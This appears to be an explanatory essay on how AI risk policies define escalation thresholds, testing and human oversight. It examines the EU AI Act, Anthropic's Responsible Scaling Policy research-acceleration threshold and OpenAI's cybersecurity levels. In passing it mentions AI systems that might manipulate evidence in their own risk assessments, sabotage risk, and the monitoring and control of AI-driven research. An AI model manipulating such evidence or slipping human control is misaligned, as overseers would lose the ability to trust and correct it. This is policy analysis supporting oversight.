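# Operational definitions in AI risk policies: escalation thresholds, adequate testing and required human oversight

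## What an operational definition is, and what a risk policy needs from one

An AI risk policy sets out when an AI system is too dangerous to build, release or use without extra precautions. AI companies write such policies for their own models, and legislatures and government agencies write them as law. Nearly all of them depend on general terms such as "high-risk", "critical capability", "adequate testing" or "meaningful human oversight". An operational definition lets people check whether such a term applies by specifying what to observe or measure, who does it, and what result makes the term apply.

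Suppose a company's policy contains the clause "high-risk models must be adequately tested", and the company is about to release a model that writes and repairs software. The product manager thinks "high-risk" refers to uses such as lending or medicine. The model isn't meant for either, and it has passed the usual test suite anyway, so she schedules the release for Friday. The security manager thinks "high-risk" refers to what a model can do. Because a model that repairs code can also find vulnerabilities, he wants outside specialists to spend two months trying to turn the model into a hacking tool. Both readings are reasonable, and their boss can't choose between them from the wording alone.

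### Bridgman's ruler

The idea of an operational definition comes from physics. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and at those pressures every existing gauge broke down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he had to devise one new measure after another to know what pressure he had reached. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". For instance, a surveyor finds the length of a house lot by laying a rod along it end over end and counting the rod lengths. In Bridgman's view, specifying that procedure defines "length".

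To measure a moving streetcar by this procedure, someone has to board it with the rod, and the procedure can't measure the distance to a star at all. Astronomers use light instead, so Bridgman considered astronomical length a different concept with the same name. He would accept the shared name only if both methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be used.

On this view, the two managers have two concepts of "high-risk". Bridgman's condition on shared names is also useful to policy writers. When a company's models start to score near the top of a test and its staff replace it with a harder one, the meaning of "high-risk" changes unnoticed unless they run both tests on the same models and check that the verdicts agree.

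Philosophers came to reject the strong form of the doctrine because, if the measurement is the concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the measurement is any good. The Stanford entry credits this point to Donald Gillies. Edward Tolman, a psychologist who studied rats, measured hunger as time since the last feeding. That works well enough in a laboratory, but a sick rat may go a day without food and not want any. We can describe that case only because hunger means more than time since feeding. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Later psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools, partial and temporary statements of what they would count as evidence.

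A risk policy needs this modest version. A test score is a measurable proxy for the danger the policy is about. A model can score below the policy's threshold and still help someone do great harm. If the policy equates danger with the score, staff have no way to raise the alarm about such a model.

### Seven parts

A definition that people can apply under pressure, and correct later, has seven parts:

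1. The thing measured. "Danger" is too broad to test. The ability to break into computer networks is about the right size.
2. The measure: which test, with what tools, how many attempts, run by whom. Much depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails once may succeed on the tenth try.
3. The cutoff, meaning the result at which the term applies.
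4. The person who decides that the result has reached the cutoff.
5. The default outcome, which is what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Tests run late and testers disagree, and without a default the release date tends to win.
6. The consequence. A threshold with nothing attached to it is only an observation.
7. The review date, because both models and tests change.

It is hard to specify who decides. The EU has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), which model providers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret that commitment, and it concentrates on the allocation of roles because that part most needs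 clarification. A drafter would do well to also name the officer who declares that a threshold has been crossed.

With all seven parts in place, the opening clause might read:

> "High-risk" is a rating of a model's ability to break into computer networks. Before any release, the evaluation team gives the model 40 practice break-ins, with ten tries at each. The model has an attacker's usual tools, and its safety refusals are switched off. A model that succeeds at eight or more of the 40 is high-risk. The chief risk officer makes that finding in writing. The model is also high-risk if the tests are incomplete or the testers disagree about the count. Nobody may release a high-risk model until outside testers have spent 20 working days trying to defeat its safeguards and the chief risk officer has accepted their report. The practice break-ins and the cutoff expire on 30 June 2027. From then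 until the board renews them, every new model is high-risk.

The two managers now get the same answer. The numbers are invented; a real drafter would base the cutoff on the harm at issue, and the number of exercises on how much error is acceptable in the decision. The clause also doesn't cover a model that is bad at break-ins but very good at writing fraudulent emails. And "accepted their report" is as vague as anything in the original, because the risk officer still has to decide what makes a report good enough.

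### Rules, standards and vehicles in the park

Lawyers describe these faults using the distinction between a rule, whose content is fixed when it is written ("eight or more"), and a standard, whose content is decided later by whoever applies it ("adequately tested").

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards by what they cost to create and apply. A rule typically costs more to create, because its drafters must work out the answer before any case arises. A standard costs more to apply, because everyone who acts under it, and every adjudicator afterwards, has to work out what it requires. Rules are therefore better suited to questions that recur often. Suppose a rule takes 400 hours to write and 2 to apply, while a standard takes 20 hours to write and 40 to apply. After *n* uses, the rule has taken 400 + 2*n* hours and the standard 20 + 40*n*, which are equal at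 *n* = 10. A company that tests a new model version every month would pass that point within a year and save time with a rule, while an agency that expects one unusual case a decade should write a standard.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas what a standard requires may be settled only after they have acted. This matters a great deal in AI because some decisions are hard to reverse. For example, a company cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them.

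Kaplow also distinguishes between when a law gets its content and how detailed it is. A ban on every model above a certain size would be a crude rule, while the seven-part clause is a much more detailed one. When people complain that rules catch the wrong cases, the cause is often crudeness, which drafters can reduce by adding detail.

Operational definitions cannot remove all doubt about which cases a rule covers. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated this with a rule that bans vehicles from a park, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the word alone does not settle whether the rule covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the "open texture" of general terms. Doubt also arises because rule-makers cannot foresee every case, and so have not decided what they want in the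 ones they miss. Someone who banned cars to keep the park quiet, for example, never weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of their toys. Fixing the definition in advance settles such cases too, but "in the dark", before anyone has considered them.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent, thought that a rule's application could be uncertain even in plain cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Anyone would call the truck a vehicle, but Fuller doubted that the ban covered it and held that nobody could tell without asking what the ban was for. The seven-part clause could run into the same problem. If the 40 exercises had leaked into a model's training data, the model might pass all of them from memory and be no more dangerous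 than before. The risk officer could notice this by checking the result against the sentence stating what "high-risk" refers to.

Hart also described how a legislature can regulate cases that vary too much for uniform rules. It can set a general requirement, such as "safe systems of work", and leave a specialised body to write the rules for each industry. It may also delay penalties until those rules are written. AI law delegates in a similar way, but often to the company being regulated.

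### Four things a threshold can count

An escalation threshold is a stated condition that, once met, moves a matter to a higher authority or triggers stricter safeguards. It can be based on computing power, capability, estimated risk or actual harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) treat computing power as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Capability is harder to measure than computing power but closer to what people care about, and risk is harder to measure and closer still.

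The best-known threshold on computing power is in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach that total. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

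A developer can forecast its training compute before it has a model to test, which no other kind of threshold allows. But the compute figure is fixed, while the capability level it represents changes, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models (*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) described the cutoff as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would pass within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, still has 10^25. It obliges the Commission to amend the figure "when necessary" but gives no date, so the seventh part of the definition is missing.

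The line also misses models that arguably belong above it. ESM3, a biology model, took 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the cutoff. The Commission may designate a smaller model by decision if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it should do so for ESM3. Developers can also get leading-edge ability from a training run below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques for this, catalogued by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computing power at run time. It points out that the Act's threshold ignores run-time computing power, as did the 10^26 reporting threshold in a US executive order, since revoked. Regulators also cannot easily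 check the figure they receive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism for verifying reported training compute. Given these weaknesses, the 10^25 line is tolerable as a first filter, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only for that purpose.

Most companies prefer capability thresholds, which specify what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found them in nine of twelve published company policies. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is useful because each new model would look harmless if it were compared only with the last one. The definition should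 also give a cutoff for how much assistance counts, but "meaningful" leaves that to judgment. Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility. Even an exact capability threshold would leave out much of what determines harm, including how many people want to misuse a model and how well prepared society is.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues sketch an AI counterpart in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Such thresholds are appealing in principle, but nobody can yet estimate these likelihoods reliably for AI because there is little data from past incidents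 and little understanding of why systems fail.

The last option is to base the threshold on actual harm, as the EU Act does with its duty to report serious incidents. This requires no forecasting, but the trigger comes after the damage, so it suits risks that may be catastrophic the first time poorly. Whole industries have learned from harm that had already happened. Behrens and Özcan note in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam in 1976. Harm counts are still worth keeping, particularly of small accidents and near misses, because they supply the data that risk estimates lack.

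### Letting risk inform capability

Koessler and colleagues proposed a way to get some of the benefit of risk thresholds without relying on bad estimates. A company first sets a limit on how much risk it will accept. Its analysts then build a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm. In one such path, a terrorist group gets the idea for a biological weapon, develops it with the AI model's help, and uses it to kill people. From the risk model, the analysts estimate how capable an AI model could become, with given safeguards, before the risk passed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company makes its everyday decisions by testing whether its models have reached it.

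Expressing hacking and biology thresholds in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, helps a company treat the two risks consistently. If it sets the thresholds separately, it may be strict about one and lax about the other without knowing it. Fixing a limit beforehand also makes it harder for the company to look at an estimate and decide it is acceptable because that is convenient.

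Koessler and colleagues themselves raise serious objections. A company that faces a fixed limit has a reason to produce low risk estimates. They suggest involving outsiders, or having separate assessors each estimate one step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the total. Choosing the limit also means deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty, and older industries show little agreement on this. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the likelihoods they accept range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A limit's scope can also affect how strict it looks. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which looks three times looser but is close to the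 old combined total of 90 in a million.

But the main difficulty is that the estimates are unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. Crossing one might mean notifying the board or running more tests. A company could even keep a capability threshold that the risk estimate suggested changing, if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible but leaves a sizeable loophole. A company that wants to release a model will easily find reasons to distrust such an unreliable estimate, which can allow the motivated reasoning that the limit was supposed to prevent. A policy would narrow this loophole by letting the stricter reading stand unless a named person overrules it in writing.

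Later rules follow the same order of priority. Under the EU Code, as METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and "may additionally" use risk estimates. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), requires large developers to describe their thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Some companies combine capability and risk in one threshold. Google DeepMind's first capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also covers risk, because it requires the model's help to result in additional expected harm "at severe scale".

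It is still an open question who should choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it. US reactor operators, for instance, must demonstrate a risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French limit is ten times stricter. British regulators rely less on numbers and ask operators for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that they have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. AI developers, by contrast, mostly set their own limits. As of April 2026, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) found no major regulatory framework that specified "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

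## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic sets its own limits in a voluntary document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 and has revised eight times since. One of the policy's capability thresholds, added in October 2024, concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic gives two reasons for adding it in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). AI that speeds up AI research could make models improve faster than anyone can evaluate them. It could also be an early sign that AI will automate research in other fields, possibly including weapons development.

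Anthropic rewrote this threshold several times before announcing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. By then, the definition was far more exact than the original, but meeting it had fewer consequences.

### Four wordings

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. It would reach the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling treats better algorithms as extra computing power, so an algorithm that does the same job with a third of the computation counts as a tripling of computing power.

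The lower level proved hard to apply, even though a research company knows what its junior researchers do. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but added that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible default, because the company did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required once it could no longer be sure that a model was below it.

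Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with a single threshold for automated research. It applies once the company judges a model able to "compress two years" of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This threshold was much higher, and automating junior researchers' work no longer triggered anything by itself. A separate threshold, for AI systems with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage, covered part of the old concern about misalignment. Anthropic conceded in the policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more measurable research thresholds with lighter safeguards. Version 3.4 includes the same concession, but Anthropic still hasn't added any.

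Readers soon noticed that "compress two years" could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, of April 2026. It said on the policy page that this did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in human research. For example, progress by human researchers might slow by half because good ideas are getting harder to find, while AI tools exactly make up the loss. Capabilities would then improve at the same pace as before, but twice as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI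 helps to build the next one faster, and there is little reason to expect that when the pace is steady. The drawback is that people may lose their grasp of research that AI mostly does, whatever its pace. In the changelog, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Hart's account of open texture would predict these revisions. Each time, someone raised a case the drafters had not considered, and the drafters had to decide what they wanted.

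### The test in version 3.4

There are two ways to meet the threshold. One is if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as "within a factor of 5". Presumably, if those people cost $1 billion a year, the models could cost up to $5 billion. This condition is fairly clear, but it would give a very late warning. Models that did 95% of the work and left the rest to a few dozen people would not meet it, even if research were already moving several times faster.

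The other route, "dramatic acceleration", is therefore the one that matters in practice. It has these conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities in aggregate to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The rate is double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips, so that the trend would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

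A footnote defines "double the rate" as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, a company's computing power grows 3× in a normal year and its algorithms become 3× more efficient, so its effective computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9×. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81×, so a company moving at double the rate gains 81× in one year. Doubling the 9× to 18× would set the cutoff at only about 1.3 times the normal pace (log 18 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.3).

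The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic insists that doubling researchers' productivity is a different thing. The table extends its example to three other cases.

| Case | Growth in computing power | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Total growth | Pace relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Algorithms improve three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |
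| Computing power grows three times as fast | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 |

Doubling researchers' productivity would at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. Chips would still arrive at the old speed, so the overall pace would rise by half. The actual gain would be smaller, because experiments have to wait for chips and researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In this example, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast to double the overall pace. The reading that Anthropic rejected in April would have set a much lower threshold. The last row also reaches 81×, but only because the company bought more chips, so it fails the automation condition.

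As an operational definition, the threshold is good on what to measure and where the cutoff lies, but weaker on the rest. It specifies no index or test for "aggregate capabilities", and Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot yet give specific details of its evaluations in advance. It attaches no probability to "expect", so a forecaster who thinks a doubling is 55% likely and one who thinks it is 95% likely could both say they expect it. It also sets no default outcome for inconclusive evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement on a risk assessment.

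### Met by expectation

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public, which had to tell investors about the company's risks. It amended the prospectus on 2 and 10 November, and Zinner (2026) compared the three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. In the first amendment it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. In the second amendment it reported that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen from current ones.

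The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the testing and safety document that accompanied the model, is dated 9 November. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. But anyone who read only the card would have missed what the filing disclosed. Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

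A prospectus is an odd place to announce that a safety threshold has been met. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covered the first amendment mainly as a financial story and put the new AI safety text at the end of the summary. Investors could take the disclosure both as support for Anthropic's claim to a technical lead and as a warning that safety constraints might slow its business, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (Yang, 2026).

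The best outside check on the determination came from METR, which studied Anthropic's research with access to private data. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. In Anthropic's example, that would mean growth of about 76× a year, against a cutoff of 81×. The published figure was true, but METR understandably thought that the public version understated the acceleration.

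METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then.

They could disagree because nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely. On the same day, METR published a broader study, which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But the plausible range for the speed-up was about 1.3 to 3 times, which in Anthropic's example would mean between 17× and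 729× a year.

The measurement is too imprecise for a cutoff of exactly 2 to settle much, so it matters a great deal that the policy doesn't specify a default outcome for unclear results. The policy could have applied the threshold once the best estimate reached 1.5, or once the top of the plausible range reached 2. On METR's figures, the pace would have met either test by early November, without any forecast.

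The choice of baseline is also a problem, because the cutoff can change depending on what is judged to have caused earlier progress. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, though it thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. If the 2025 pace counts as progress without significant help from AI, and it lasted for three model generations, later progress has to double that pace to reach the threshold.

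There is a good argument for letting expectations count toward the threshold. Benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research that produced it is over, so a company that waited for them would make its safety decisions late. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic has admitted that it missed an earlier acceleration.

Outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said that it was removing information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since applying this threshold shouldn't produce a guide to speeding up AI research. Even so, the public learned that Anthropic expected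 a doubling without learning which models it had in mind, how large an acceleration it expected or when.

### What the determination triggered

Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to do very little beyond what it was already doing or planning. The company's plans for this level of capability, listed in version 3.4, include ambitious research projects on security and systematic tests of how Claude behaves. Anthropic also aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It wants its internal testers to become better at getting around its models' safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for doing so. It would publish risk reports on all this, subject to outside review.

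But a footnote warns readers not to take the list as "indicating any separate or additional plans". The list summarises commitments from elsewhere, mainly the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". Some of the work was also well under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on internal testers on 6 October, five weeks before the determination. Starting early is commendable, but it also means that the threshold itself prompted little change.

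Two provisions do depend on the threshold, and the November determination fits both of them badly.

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it" crosses the research threshold. The determination, however, was about the company's pace and about models that it had yet to name. Read literally, the determination made no existing model highly capable, and the system card had just placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. Anthropic had added a way for a whole company to meet the threshold, but the review requirement still applied only to individual models. There is a similar gap in the duty to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, because an expectation about future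 models does not trigger that duty.

In the other provision, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has built, or will imminently build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Expected models could meet the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet because it requires clear evidence about competitors' unreleased work. Anthropic also promises that if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. This would also require strong evidence about every relevant competitor.

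The determination also did not add a requirement that a person approve research decisions. Under "eyes on everything", Anthropic records what happens and has AI look through the records, but nobody has to sign off before an AI system chooses an experiment or changes a training method. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, but that duty applies whether or not the company has met the threshold.

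This omission is striking because Anthropic itself warned investors that it "may lose visibility" into processes that people might then struggle to understand and control. According to Yang, it also said in the 2 November amendment that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible, and that it was considering changing the policy to preserve human control. Eight days later it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December, and the page still lists version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

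Anthropic did take a bigger step on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the aim was to make sure safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in five principles for future legislation. One of these is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which is very close to the threshold's subject. Still, the pause appears to have been voluntary, because version 3.4 requires a delay only in the two situations involving competitors and otherwise leaves Anthropic free to pause when it sees fit.

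### From fixed levels to argued cases

Earlier versions of the policy would have required more. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were already in place. These safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels, each a set of security and deployment protections. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its current protections, such as those meant to keep its models from helping with biological weapons, but in version 3.0 it stopped using them to specify what future models will need.

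Instead, the policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For the research threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not get significant help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Under the policy, the controls must restrain the chief executive too. Security would probably have to be close to the fourth of the five levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic recommends these demanding standards for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

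Anthropic replaced lists of controls with arguments and, at the same time, turned commitments into recommendations. The case for the first change is much stronger than the case for the second.

Anthropic said it gave up the lists because they were "overly rigid" for capabilities nobody had seen yet. It had made similar changes before. In October 2024, after missing some of its own testing requirements in the first year, it replaced prespecified tests with a duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models that needed them. In Kaplow's terms, Anthropic was replacing rules with standards, and a standard is the reasonable choice for a question that comes up rarely and in a form that is hard to predict.

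Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly, and thinks that third parties should ideally decide whose arguments are adequate. For now, its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

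External reviewers can criticise the result but can't block it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding was about the quality of the argument, and the risk may well have been low. But version 3.4 of the policy prescribes no consequence when an argument fails, and a policy that relies on arguments ought to prescribe one.

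This judgment may also get harder as models improve. The policy warns that AI systems might one day produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and that they might manipulate the evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* already includes a section on Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment.

Anthropic justifies the weaker commitments by pointing to a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on leading models, which could leave the world less safe. The problem is real, but Anthropic loosened its commitments in anticipation of it, writing in version 3.0 that the situation "has not yet arisen".

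Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. A personal post defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this account, people who thought the company could not change its commitments had misread the policy.

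The defence is right about the text, but a promise still constrains a company somewhat even if the company can revise it. Under the old policy, a company that wanted to release a model without the required safeguards would first have had to rewrite its rules in public and explain why. The new policy lets it release the model and report that it has not yet met a goal.

The loss seems greatest at the threshold for automated research. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic still commits to maintain at least a stated level of protection once its models reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. At the threshold for automated research, it commits only to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Yet Anthropic's own reason for having this threshold is that faster AI research could make all the other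 dangers arrive very quickly.

Anthropic could keep its argued cases and still restore some of that force. For example, it could promise that once it expects to meet the threshold, it won't start a larger training run until an outside reviewer has accepted its safety argument. The reviewer would still have room for judgement in applying a standard, but a weak argument would at least delay the next model.

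## OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking capability

OpenAI has made a firmer written promise than any in Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, and it released the model two days later.

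OpenAI had begun restricting work on Astra on 7 August, before it knew whether the model was Critical, so two days is less abrupt than it sounds. Its actions while it was unsure mattered more than the formal finding.

### High and Critical

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and issued version 2 in April 2025. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model counts as High if it makes existing dangers significantly worse, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

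The cybersecurity thresholds use some security jargon. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. An exploit is a way of using a flaw to attack a system. A hardened system is one that its operators have made difficult to attack, for example by installing updates promptly and removing features they don't need.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
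|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws | Secure the model during development, and have safeguards against misuse before public release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Develop, without human intervention, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out "novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal | Halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

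These definitions usefully describe tasks that testers can set, but "many" could mean five systems or five hundred. "Novel" is also hard to apply, because most attacks combine known techniques in some new way, so a tester could call nearly all of them novel or nearly none. If "all severity levels" is taken literally, a model that found only the most dangerous flaws would fall short of Critical because it missed the minor ones.

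AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". It describes the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and the Critical one as "extremely high".

OpenAI fills some of these gaps with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed the threshold for Critical capability. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs the test results with other evidence. It can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the Critical threshold, or ask for deeper testing. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The indicative thresholds work as rules, but the group applies a standard when it decides whether a model has reached Critical. The published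 definitions don't include the indicative thresholds.

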